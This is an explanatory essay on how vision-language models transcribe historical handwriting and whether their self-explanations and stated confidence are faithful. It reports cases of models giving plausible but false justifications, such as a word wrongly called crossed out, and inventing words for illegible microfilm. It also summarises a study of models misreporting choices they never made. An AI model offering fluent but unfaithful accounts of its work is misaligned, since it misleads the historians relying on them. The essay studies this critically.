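# Language models' explanations of their transcription choices and their reports of uncertainty

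## Asking a model why it read a word as it did

Archivists, historians and genealogists increasingly use vision-language models to transcribe handwritten documents. These are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text, so a user can supply a photograph of a letter and ask for a transcription. The model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, so "Annapolis" may come out as "Ann" followed by "apolis". Users can also ask the model why it chose a particular word and how sure it is. A model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations tend to be fluent and detailed. Most research on how accurately they describe what happened inside the model has used other tasks, such as answering questions and classifying text, and very little has used handwriting.

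### A project that publishes the model's reasons

Mark Baggett's online exhibit *Using AI to Read Historic Letters* shows letters of the early presidents of Texas A&M University, each with a transcription and a commentary on it, both by Google's Gemini. On the exhibit's *About the Project* page, Baggett writes that he asks the model to transcribe each letter and to "rationalize", which means explaining why it chose certain words, how it handled difficult handwriting and how it used historical context to fill in blanks. He writes that earlier software was often a "black box" that gave a text with little explanation. He hopes the commentaries will help librarians and historians see where the model excels and where it struggles.

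A program that Baggett describes in *The Engine* sends each page image to Gemini with a prompt and receives a transcript and a commentary. The prompt, which he prints in *The Digital Paleographer*, instructs the model to preserve the original spelling and line breaks, to write "[?]" where it is uncertain and "[illegible]" where it cannot read, and to return only the transcribed text. The commentary comes from a second pass, or from a combined request, in which the program prompts the model to reflect on its work.

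Baggett's program looks for three kinds of justification. A visual justification appeals to the shape of the ink. In his sample, a letter is an "S" and not an "L" because it has a distinct top loop that matches the writer's previous pages. The GDELT Project's post *Gemini For Museums* contains a similar answer from actual use. When asked to verify its reading of a pencil note in a book of 1539, Gemini replied that one word starts with "a distinct 'p' with a descending tail" and that "purchased" was therefore the exact fit.

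A contextual inference is based on what the text is about. Baggett's example is the partly obscured word "University", which the model supplies from the surrounding sentence and the document's provenance. In *AI With Historical Instincts?* (2026), Ben Brumfield of the transcription platform FromThePage describes giving Gemini a page in a very difficult hand, with no information about it. In its displayed reasoning, Gemini picked out the place names "Fish Creek" and "Batoche" and the words "Rebel" and "Battle", and concluded that the page was about the North-West Rebellion of 1885 in Canada.

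The remaining kind, resolution of ambiguity, covers, for example, why the text contains a "[?]" or why the model ignored a strike-through. In *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, the historian Dan Cohen (2025) describes receiving a note of this sort after giving Gemini a letter that the mathematician George Boole wrote in 1850. In the note, Gemini explained that a surname could be "Davis", "Davin" or perhaps "Savin". Cohen could also open almost 2,000 words of displayed reasoning about the letter. He thought this reasoning put into words what a paleography class teaches, which is to study the letter shapes across the document and then consider context, grammar and usage. In his *Acknowledgements*, Baggett credits Cohen's article with helping him see that the model behaves much like a trained paleographer.

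Baggett goes further than this comparison when he writes that the commentary "explains how the AI decided to read it". That is a stronger claim than that the commentary gives good reasons for the reading, and it doesn't fit well with his description of the procedure. If the program asks for the commentary in a second pass, the model has already produced the reading when it starts to explain it. Yet he also calls the commentary the model's chain of thought, a term for reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He adds that when the model misreads a word, the commentary often reveals a logical but incorrect path, and that this helps people validate the work. It may well help in some cases, but he offers this as an observation and reports no test of it.

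In at least one published case, the model's explanation was wrong about the page itself. Cohen gave Gemini a 1799 letter from Charles Carroll to Alexander Hamilton and judged the result "another perfect job". Gemini had marked the word "transmitted" as crossed out and explained in a note that Carroll probably wanted to avoid repeating himself, since "transmitting" appears a few lines later, and then forgot to insert a new word. Alix Chagué, who works on automatic transcription, looked at the image and found that the word was not crossed out. She writes in *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* that such notes "sound good, even if they are false". Anyone with the image can catch this error, and manuscript editors have long tried to let their readers make such checks.

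### How editors record doubtful letters

A transcriber looks at a mark and decides which letters or word it represents, and the result is a reading. This takes no effort when the handwriting is clear. In *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri*, the papyrologist Herbert Youtie (1966) argued that when the writing is damaged, the handwriting alone is not enough. The transcriber forms an idea of what the writer meant, uses it to predict the words in the difficult stretch, and returns to the ink to see whether the prediction makes it legible. If it does, the prediction becomes a reading; otherwise the transcriber discards it and constructs another. Youtie concluded that true and false readings come from the same mental process.

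Editors therefore mark the letters they doubt. Papyrologists put a dot under such a letter, following the Leiden system of signs, which Fournet, Ast and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Editing Papyri*, date to 1931. EpiDoc is a set of rules for encoding inscriptions and papyri in TEI, the markup standard of the Text Encoding Initiative. Its page *Ambiguous Characters (Leiden underdotted)* (2025) prescribes the dot when traces of a character survive but do not identify it unambiguously outside its context. In both EpiDoc and TEI, the editor encloses the doubtful characters in an element named "unclear". The reference page for TEI's *&lt;unclear&gt;* allows the editor to add a reason, such as fading or an eccentric ductus (the way the writer forms the strokes). EpiDoc uses "unclear" more strictly, only for the physical state of the characters, and has a separate code for doubt about what a word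 or name means.

Less specialised projects use a question mark in square brackets. The Massachusetts Historical Society, in its *Full Transcription Guidelines and Tips for Volunteer Transcribers*, asks for a best guess written as "[Foster?]". In *Reading a Transcription*, part of the school materials for the Newberry Library in Chicago, Austin and Thompson (2022) explain that "[?]" may either replace a word that the transcriber could not make out or follow a guessed word. In the prompt, Baggett tells Gemini to use this sign.

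None of these signs is a measurement. Youtie took the dot to represent the editor's state of mind, and at minimum to mean that the editor is "in some way disturbed" about the letter. He found it difficult, if not impossible, for two editors to agree on where to put the dots, or even for one editor to agree with himself from one day to the next. Scholars had also shown that many undotted passages were wrong. The dots do help readers form their own judgment. In his view, an edition is only evidence about the papyrus, and a scholar who accepts its text becomes as responsible for it as the editor.

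Editors print the reasons for their readings on the same principle. Fournet and colleagues recommend publishing photographs as completely as possible. If an editor can't decide which breathing mark to put on a name in Greek script, they suggest omitting the mark and explaining the doubt in the commentary. At American University, the editors of Zachary Taylor's and Millard Fillmore's letters go over each manuscript at least four times, with at least two people taking part, and travel to the archive when a word is unclear in the scan, as their director recounts in *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026). These practices work because a second person can look at the same ink.

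An editor can justify a reading without being a good observer of his own mind. Youtie thought that the ideas which solve a difficult passage "seem to float up from subconscious levels of thought", and that nobody has a ready answer to the question of how they form. But an editor who points to the tail of a letter is making an argument about the page, and readers can check it there, however he arrived at the reading. A model's explanation can serve as the same kind of argument. Baggett's commentaries, however, also include a claim about how the machine reached its decision, which readers can't confirm by examining the letter.

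### Hopkins or Hoskins

In a constructed example, an old letter mentions a man whose surname could be "Hopkins" or "Hoskins". The third letter has faded, and there is a trace of a stroke below the line. A vision-language model writes "Hopkins". When the user asks why, the model cites the descender of the "p", the part that hangs below the line.

An editor given that answer would check whether the stroke belongs to this letter or reaches up from a word in the line below, and whether the writer's other "p"s have such a tail. The editor would also check whether the writer used the long "s", an older form of the letter that also drops below the line in many hands. If the doubt remains, the edition prints "[Hopkins?]" and a note gives the reason. The user has to find out separately whether the reading is right, whether the explanation describes how the model reached it, and whether the model's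 confidence helps predict its errors.

Whether the man was called Hopkins is a question about the document, and a clearer signature or a parish register might settle it. For whole collections, researchers summarise correctness as the character error rate (CER), the number of character edits needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. When Gemini read "Vetos" as "Votes" in one of the Taylor and Fillmore letters, it got two characters wrong, which on a page of 2,000 characters would be a CER of 0.1%, but the error drastically changed a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. Confusing "Hopkins" with "Hoskins" would be an error of only one character. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, also found that a wrong name hardly affects the score, though it alters the facts. They tested models on typewritten files from the Uruguayan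 dictatorship, where the best median CER was 1.72%.

Neither a low error rate nor fluent text shows the reader where the errors are. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Transcribe Historic Documents?*, Brumfield (2024) ran a Revolutionary-era draft from Virginia through an older recognition tool and through GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. The older tool turned a passage about emancipating slaves into obvious garble, which would have alerted him to a problem. GPT-4o returned sensible prose with no hint of slavery. Users want to question the model about its choices partly because its mistakes look like good text.

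The research literature distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. "It has the descender of a 'p'" will convince most people who can see a tail on the page. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the output, so this one is faithful only if the stroke led the model to produce "Hopkins". The model might instead have produced "Hopkins" because that is the more familiar surname, or because a Hopkins appears elsewhere in the letter, and it might have done so whatever the word's third letter looked like. The explanation would then be unfaithful, even though the descender is there on the page.

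An explanation can also be faithful when the reading is wrong. Suppose the stroke did tip the model towards "Hopkins", but it came from the line beneath and the man was called Hoskins. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make this point about self-explanations in general, and the more troubling one that a convincing explanation can hide its own unfaithfulness. They also state outright that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, though some experiments on models' internal states give reason to dispute this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for user-friendly systems may be making explanations more plausible but less faithful.

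How plausible an explanation seems also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor sees the flawed reasoning. Paleography has its own technical terms. Gemini gave the GDELT Project a letter-by-letter analysis of a faded inscription in the book of 1539, using the terms of old German cursive and calling one letter "undeniably a lowercase i". The project's post concludes that the text is too illegible to make out fully. A reader without training in German hands can judge such an analysis by little more than its tone.

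A faithful explanation of one error could help a historian decide which other words to check, though it may not matter much for the word itself, which the historian can check against the page. Gardella and colleagues distinguish a visual misreading, such as an "e" taken for a "c", from a word that fits the context but has no visual basis, and "Hopkins" could be either. If the model misjudged a faint stroke, the other names at risk are those in faint ink. If it wrote the name it expected, unusual names are at risk everywhere, including on clean pages that nobody plans to check. A faithful explanation would help to tell these errors apart, while a merely plausible one could lead the historian to check the wrong places.

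Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in words or as a number when asked. Here, the model might say that it is quite sure of "Hopkins". Testing whether stated confidence is reliable requires many readings, to see whether those the model calls doubtful are wrong more often than those it calls certain. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. Cohen praised Gemini for candour when it stopped partway through a Jane Austen letter with writing running across other writing, while the director of the Taylor and Fillmore edition found it reluctant to admit uncertainty about words. In the reasoning displayed for Boole's letter, Gemini twice expressed confidence in "take a long walk occasionally", then favoured "every evening", and finally transcribed "occasionally [try]". Chagué thinks the extra word is a mistake for part of a word that Boole hyphenated. The brackets were in the right place,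 but the note beneath them offered only "try" and "by" as possibilities.

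## How the image and the language prior produce a reading

When a vision-language model transcribes a photographed letter, each word it writes depends on both the image and the model's language prior, which is what the model would predict the passage says without the image. This prior comes from the model's training and from the text it already has, including the user's instructions and the lines it has just transcribed.

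### From the page to the next token

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a typical model. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually one for each small patch of the page. A connector converts these into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the instructions. The patches don't have to line up with the letters, so the descender of a "p" may fall in a different patch from the rest of the letter.

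The language model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Each probability depends on the image, the instructions and everything written so far. If the model has written "Hopkins" near the top of a letter, it is more likely to write "Hopkins" again further down, which helps if the first reading was right but can also repeat a mistake.

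In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same page can produce different transcriptions. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides each token's score by the temperature *T*, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and temperatures above 1 make it less likely. By convention, temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

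Not every service lets the user set the temperature. Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if the user tries. Where sampling is available, variation between runs can serve as a measure of doubt, and Mattingly (2026) uses it this way in *Where the Readings Disagree*.

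Older recognition programs lack a language model trained beforehand on large amounts of text. *A Free Lunch?* (2026) describes the design that has dominated historical text recognition for the last decade, in which a network trained on images of single lines and their transcriptions converts each line into characters. Newer systems add such a model in the hope that knowledge of the language will raise accuracy. One of them, DTrOCR, starts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

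### The odds on "Hopkins"

In the example of the faded surname, suppose that without the image the model would favour "Hopkins" over "Hoskins" by 10 to 1, since it is the more familiar name. Suppose also that the surviving strokes favour "Hoskins" by 7 to 1, because the trace below the line looks more like this writer's long "s" than like the tail of a "p". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, multiplies the two:

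odds of "Hopkins" to "Hoskins" = 10/1 × 1/7 = 10/7

If no other name is possible, "Hopkins" has a probability of 10/17, or about 59%, and "Hoskins" has the remaining 41%.

Greedy decoding would write "Hopkins" every time, even though the ink fits "Hoskins" better. Sampling at temperature 1 would write "Hoskins" in about 41 runs out of 100. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds for "Hopkins" become (10/7)², which raises its probability to 67%. At a temperature of 2, its probability falls to 54%. A reader of the finished transcription can't see any of this, because the word looks the same whether its probability was 59% or 99%.

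Clearer ink can overcome the prior, but the more unusual the word, the clearer the ink has to be. If the strokes favoured "Hoskins" by 100 to 1, it would have a probability of 91%. If the man had a name so rare that the prior was 1,000 to 1 against it, equally clear strokes would give the correct name a probability of only 9%, and the model would write the wrong name even though the word was fairly legible.

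Bayes' rule is an idealisation of what the network does. The network computes one set of probabilities from the image and the text together, rather than storing the prior and the evidence of the strokes as two numbers and multiplying them. It may give the strokes more or less weight than Bayes' rule would. Youtie's papyrologist goes back to the ink to test a prediction, but a model has no such separate step unless it writes out some reasoning first. Researchers find out how much the prior contributes by changing what is on the page or taking the image away.

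### Words that are misspelled on the page

Lee and colleagues at Amazon took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and produced a clean page image of each altered text. A faithful transcription would reproduce the alterations. A model that turns "prbolem" into "problem" has replaced legible print with a more probable word.

Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems and measured the word error rate, the word-level equivalent of the character error rate. On the English pages, the alterations raised this rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional programs and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose vision-language models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with an increase of no more than 0.23 points. On words with scrambled letters, none of Gemini 3 Flash's errors restored the original word, compared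 with 24% of errors for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for documents.

These are shares of the errors, which were uncommon. GPT-5.4-mini got 3.4% of the scrambled words wrong and olmOCR got 4.8% wrong. The results don't fit well with Lee and colleagues' explanation that specialised models rewrite less because training on documents has weakened their priors. The two systems with the highest shares of restored words were both specialised.

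In a further test, they highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words. The rate was 10% for six-letter words and zero for words of eight letters or more. The model restored none of the words whose letters had been replaced with random ones, presumably because a string like "xkpmewqi" isn't close to any real word. Some of its other errors were words from elsewhere on the same page.

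Lee and colleagues then compared the model's internal vectors for the original word and the scrambled one. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the vectors in the last layer differed least. They conclude that rewriting depends on how far the scrambling shifts the model's internal representation. But the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so its vectors would be similar whenever the model was about to give the same answer for both words, whatever the cause. The finding is therefore less precise about where the rewriting happens than it seems.

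They also found that, on average, the model gave more attention to the scrambled words than to the originals. Attention is the weight that a part of the input carries in the calculation. They infer from this that the model detects the alteration and rewrites the word anyway. But the averages include the many words that the model copied correctly. Nearly all the restorations occurred in a quarter of the cases, and in those cases attention to the word was slightly lower than in the rest.

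Models make similar corrections when transcribing real archives. Gardella and colleagues prompted models to preserve the spelling in typewritten Uruguayan files. Qwen 3.6, the model with the lowest median error rate, still corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. A historian who noticed the second misspelling in the transcription might conclude that the model had kept all the others. The older program docTR didn't correct spelling, but it did introduce recognition errors.

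The prompt also told the models to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text. On a patch of microfilm with no recoverable writing, most of them produced plausible words instead. Different models produced different words for the same patch, which Gardella and colleagues take as a sign that the words came from the language prior. This inference is reasonable, since the patch had no readable text that the words could have come from. Gardella and colleagues also found wrong names and countries where the typing was perfectly legible, so poor image quality can't explain all the substitutions.

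### Measuring how much a word depended on the image

An error that forms a real word doesn't show on its own how much the image contributed to it, even though it looks like a guess from context. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this contribution in *Reading or Guessing?*. They compared five open vision-language models with two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts.

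On real scans, neither type of system was consistently more accurate. In Greek, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B had the same median CER, 4.1%. In Arabic, Kraken had 3.1% and the best vision-language model 10.5%, while Tesseract was worst of all at 24.6%. Kraken had the advantage of training on similar editions. The vision-language models' mistakes were more often real words. In Arabic, 45% of their misread words were real words, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract.

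The team then made clearly printed pages of nonsense text. In one version they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in another they shuffled each sentence's letters across its words while keeping the word lengths. For each type of system, the table gives the median rise in CER, in percentage points, and the range across systems.

| | Greek, words shuffled | Greek, letters shuffled | Arabic, words shuffled | Arabic, letters shuffled |
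|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | 0.2 to 0.6 | 12.6 to 42.5 | 0.0 to 1.7 | 10.6 to 26.2 |
| Traditional programs | 0.0 to 0.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 | −0.4 to 0.0 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Shuffling the words did little harm, so the spelling patterns the models have learned seem to matter much more here than the sentence patterns. The traditional programs also did worse on shuffled letters. They may have picked up some spelling patterns from their training lines, although Lee and colleagues describe such programs as having essentially no language prior. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the higher error rates they found are consistent with the models repairing nonsense into real words, but that the models might simply be bad at unfamiliar sequences of letters.

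To separate these possibilities, they calculated what they call image gain. For a token *t* that the model wrote, it is defined as

gain(*t*) = log *p*(*t* | image, prompt) − log *p*(*t* | prompt)

The first term is the logarithm of the token's probability when the model has the image. The second is the same logarithm with the image removed. In both cases the model also has its own earlier transcription, so only the image differs. A high gain means the image made the token much more probable, and a gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write it without the image.

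If we treat each name in the surname example as a single token, "Hopkins" has a probability of 91% without the image and 59% with it, a gain of −0.44 using natural logarithms. "Hoskins" goes from 9% to 41%, a gain of 1.51. Greedy decoding would therefore print "Hopkins", even though the image made it less likely.

Karamolegkou and colleagues could calculate image gain for only three of their five models, since it requires access to the probabilities and a valid run without the image. On the Greek scans, they compared errors that changed a whole word with errors in accents and similar marks. For olmOCR-2-7B, the median gain was 0.17 for wrong words and 1.40 for wrong accents. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the order was reversed, with medians of 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for wrong accents. If the logarithms are natural, the image made a typical wrong word about 1.2 times as probable as it was without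 the image for olmOCR-2-7B, and about seven times as probable for Qwen3-VL-8B. Comparisons within each page found differences in the same directions, though the difference was much smaller for olmOCR-2-7B (0.31) and similar for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.68). For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, there was no significant difference.

Similar errors thus depended on the image to different degrees in different models. When olmOCR wrote a wrong Greek word, it would often have been nearly as likely to write that word without the image, whereas the image had usually made Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong Greek words more likely. A reader couldn't detect this difference from the transcriptions alone. The pattern didn't hold for Arabic, where wrong words had a lower median gain than wrong accents in all three models.

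Correctly transcribed Greek tokens also had low median gains, between 0.45 and 1.12, because much of any text is easy to predict from what comes before. A low gain alone is therefore not a sign of error. Reducing the influence of the prior does not always help either. The team tried this by boosting the tokens that the image makes more probable, which lowered the CER of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

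### How accurate the readings are

Average error rates can hide very uneven results. In Gardella and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%. It did very well on most pages, but a few failures were bad enough to raise the mean to more than six times the median. Vision-language models sometimes left out large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same tokens, often where the typist had used long rows of dots. docTR's median CER was much worse, at 5.74%, but its mean was slightly better, at 10.23%. An archive with thousands of pages would need to know both figures and would want to find the failed pages first.

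The historian Mark Humphries (2025) reported the best-known result for English handwriting, now a year old, in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. He and Lianne Leddy ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times on each of 50 documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words in all. The CER was 1.67% counting every difference from the correct text, and 0.69% ignoring differences in punctuation, capitals and the like. On the stricter measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a CER of 4.28%, and the OpenAI model in the comparison had 16.81%. At temperature 0, Gemini transcribed the same image almost identically each time.

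Humphries counted 61% of Gemini's errors as changes to something more probable than what the writer wrote, such as a modern spelling or a standardised capital. He estimates that the model avoided such changes 99% of the time. Only 6% of the errors were wrong names and numbers, which are hard to predict from context. He got the 61% by comparing the output with the correct text, and didn't measure the model's probabilities with and without the image. Given the Greek results, some of the 61% may not have come from the prior alone. A faint final letter, for example, could also have contributed to a modernised spelling.

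A follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (Humphries, 2026), compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three models got 33 words wrong in the same way. About a third of these errors were corrected or modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". The language priors of models from different companies can evidently lead to the same misreading, at least for very unusual spellings.

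The effect of letting a model reason before it answers is less clear. Later tokens depend on the reasoning, so it can change the reading. Humphries got his best results with Gemini's "thinking" set to the minimum, and suggests that more thinking makes the model revise readings that were correct at first. In the Uruguayan test, reasoning improved Qwen 3.6's median CER from 2.01% to 1.72% but worsened its mean from 9.19% to 11.17%.

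A test log from August 2026 contains an example of such second-guessing. Serif and Hindermann (2026) gave pages of a 15th-century German manuscript to Thinking Machines' model Inkling. In its written reasoning, the model first read a word as "pferit". It then noted that "pferdt" was likely, given the word for a horse, and went back and forth between the two. It kept "pferit", reasoning that it had to transcribe what was there. It reached the 2,048-token limit while still rechecking lines and gave no final answer. The recorded CER for the run is 38.1%, but the average output for the 12 images was only ten tokens short of the limit. Most of the answers were probably cut off, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the model reads.

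Accuracy also depends heavily on the language and script. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on historical documents in 29 groups of languages. Text from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model at the time, was on average 80.9% similar to the correct version for print and 63.6% for handwriting. In a study published in November 2026, Yaqoob and colleagues tested models on 2,465 lines of handwritten Urdu. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a CER of 17.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 had 26.6%. Neither is its maker's strongest model, but both did better than a recogniser trained on printed Urdu, which had a CER of 30.8%. Claude declined to transcribe five lines, explaining that the handwriting was too hard to read. Yaqoob and colleagues checked these lines and found them unusually hard even for a fluent reader.

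The same team also gave models another program's transcription along with the image. With the text from the printed-Urdu recogniser, Gemini's CER fell to 14.1% and Claude's to 20.8%. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made that text slightly worse on average. A draft transcription therefore also influences the reading, and how much it helps depends on both the draft and the model.

Specialised recognisers have also continued to improve. In June 2026 the transcription platform Transkribus released Text Titan II, which reads print and handwriting in Latin script. By the company's own figure, its average character error rate is about 47% lower than its predecessor's (Prokop, 2026, *Introducing Text Titan II*).

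In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), Humphries describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest general models of autumn 2026, an existing 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook to correct against 353 images. Over a few hours, the model checked quantities, prices and totals against one another and corrected entries accordingly. Humphries reports no CER, so the result can't be compared directly with the 1.67% for Gemini 3. He had given the same task to two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and neither completed it as thoroughly. Numbers are hard to predict from the surrounding words, but a column of prices has to add up to its total, which gave the model a check on doubtful figures that the language prior could not provide.

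## How the answer to "why?" is generated

A vision-language model answers the question "why did you read this as 'Hopkins'?" the same way it transcribes the letter, one token at a time. The software adds the question to the end of the conversation, so each token of the explanation depends on the instructions, the image, the transcription and the question. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes producing an explanation as just another run of the model.

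The explanation is therefore a likely continuation of the conversation. Handbooks of paleography, notes in printed editions and online discussions of family letters all contain answers to similar questions. These answers usually cite the shape of a letter, a similar word elsewhere on the page or the sense of the passage. A model trained on such texts will tend to answer in the same way, and to defend the word already in the transcription, because justifications usually defend a choice already made. Later training, in which people or other models rate the answers, doesn't obviously correct this. A rater with the image can tell whether the "p" has a tail, but not whether the tail led the model to write "Hopkins".

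A model's written reasons can affect its reading of a name only if it writes them first. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that asking for an explanation also changes how accurately a model answers. Baggett's two ways of getting a commentary, a second pass and a combined request, may therefore produce different readings as well as different commentaries.

### What carries over to the second question

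If the user asks "why?" in the same conversation, the model still has the transcription, and it also has the image unless the application removes it. If the user pastes only the transcription into a new conversation, the model has no image, but it can still reply that the third letter has the descender of a "p".

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and users see at most a summary of it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. If Claude went back and forth between "Hopkins" and "Hoskins" in this hidden reasoning, that passage would be the best source for an answer to "why?", provided it is still in the sequence when the user asks.

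Whether the earlier reasoning is still available depends on the company, the model and the application. By default, Claude Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6 and all Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from earlier turns. With older Opus and Sonnet models, the service removes it once the user sends another message. The reasoning can also be lost when a conversation moves from one model to another, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, and some applications switch models automatically. If the conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, for example, the service drops the earlier reasoning without an error message and Claude answers without it.

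OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a similar division. By default, models released before GPT-5.6 do not receive the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models do. The service also removes reasoning when the conversation moves to another family of models and, from GPT-6.2 on, when someone edits the text before that reasoning.

Google's models since Gemini 3.5 Flash use their earlier reasoning if the application sends it back in encrypted form, according to Google's *Thought Signatures*. Leaving it out of an ordinary text conversation causes no error, and Google suggests clearing it in long conversations to save money. If the developer has Google's server store the conversation, the server sends the reasoning back to the model, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Gemini 3 Pro, which Humphries ran on his 50 documents, predates 3.5 Flash, so it would presumably answer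 a follow-up question without the reasoning behind its reading.

The user of a transcription website can't easily tell which of these cases applies. Asking the model to repeat its hidden reasoning may not help, because the service may refuse such a request on several Claude models, including Fable 5.2. At the minimum "thinking" setting, which worked best for Humphries, the model may also have written nothing about a particular surname in its reasoning.

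### Stored states and layers

The model also has access to some of the calculations behind its earlier words. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes the vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it. At every layer, the network computes two more vectors for each token from the output of the layer below. The key determines how much attention later tokens give to this token, and the value is the information they receive from it. At layer *ℓ*, a token *t* receives the sum

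Σ *a*(*t*, *s*) × value(*s*, *ℓ*), over every token *s* up to and including *t*

where *a*(*t*, *s*) is the attention that *t* gives to *s* at that layer.

This arrangement limits what an explanation can draw on. In a model with 60 layers, when the network processes a token of the explanation, layer 20 can use what the network computed about earlier tokens through layer 19. Only layer 60 can use what it computed through layer 59. Later tokens cannot use the output of layer 60, which determines the scores for the next token. The software picks a token and feeds only that token back into the first layer. If the network chose between the two surnames in its last few layers, the explanation has very few layers left in which to turn that computation into words.

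The network predicts each token from the position before it, so the states that matter most for "Hopkins" belong to the preceding token, perhaps "Mr". Services can keep the keys and values in memory between turns or recompute them from the same text and image, with the same result apart from rounding. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the user's question doesn't change the earlier states. When the model answers, it therefore has keys and values from its earlier computation available, as well as the words it wrote.

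But this holds only if the earlier text stays the same. When a service drops the hidden reasoning, the network must process the transcription again without it, and the new keys and values differ from those that led to "Hopkins". Anthropic notes that dropping a block of reasoning changes the saved material from that point onward. The model then explains its reading from states it did not have while transcribing.

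### The draw between "Hopkins" and "Hoskins"

In the worked example, sampling at temperature 1 picks "Hopkins" with a probability of 59% and "Hoskins" with 41%. Ordinary software outside the network generates the random number that decides the draw. Just before the draw, the network is in the same state whichever name is picked, so nothing in that state can explain why this run produced one and not the other. After the draw, the network receives the sampled token as input but no record of the random number. A complete answer to "why?" would name the factors behind the probabilities and add that the draw happened to pick "Hopkins".

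Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested how two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, talked about choices they had not yet made. A prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to this point and therefore the same internal state, so the model couldn't have settled on different options in different runs. But when Shkolnikov asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

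In a comparison prompt that stated the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the option's content instead of its number, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. They could evidently retain a secret choice when the conversation contained one.

In the version most relevant to transcription, Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and then put the result into the conversation. The models' later answers matched it in about 99% of cases, and their explanations also followed whichever option was sampled. When the prompt supplied a reason along with the choice, the models repeated that reason. Shkolnikov calls it "deferred commitment" when researchers take a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason existed earlier.

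Like the sampled option, a surname in a transcription is already in the text when the user asks about it. If a historian had the model transcribe the page 100 times and asked for a reason each time, we would expect about 59 explanations of why the name is "Hopkins" and 41 of why it is "Hoskins". Many in the first group would probably cite the tail of a "p", and many in the second a long "s". Both groups would be describing the same stroke, and the network would have been in the same state before every draw. This extrapolates from Shkolnikov's models, which chose from lists and didn't read handwriting.

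Sampling can also produce a word other than the one the model gave the highest probability. Another of Shkolnikov's tests gave the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. On questions like this, the models sometimes answered falsely even when they had given the true answer the higher probability. The sampling settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 situations for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those situations about one answer in five was false. In the surname example, a model that printed "Hoskins" this way would go on to defend a reading that it had ranked second.

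The argument covers only the last step, from the odds to the output word. The image and the language prior had already produced the odds, and an explanation could in principle describe them accurately. When a word has a probability of 99%, the draw hardly matters, and in greedy decoding there is no draw. But users mostly ask about doubtful words, where the draw matters most, and they can't always turn sampling off. The fixed settings of Anthropic's recent models exclude only the least likely tokens, which together have roughly 1% of the probability, so both surnames would stay in the draw.

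### What the answer about the descender could be

The model's answer, that the third letter has the descender of a "p", could be a report of what caused its transcription choice, the result of a fresh look at the page, or a generic justification.

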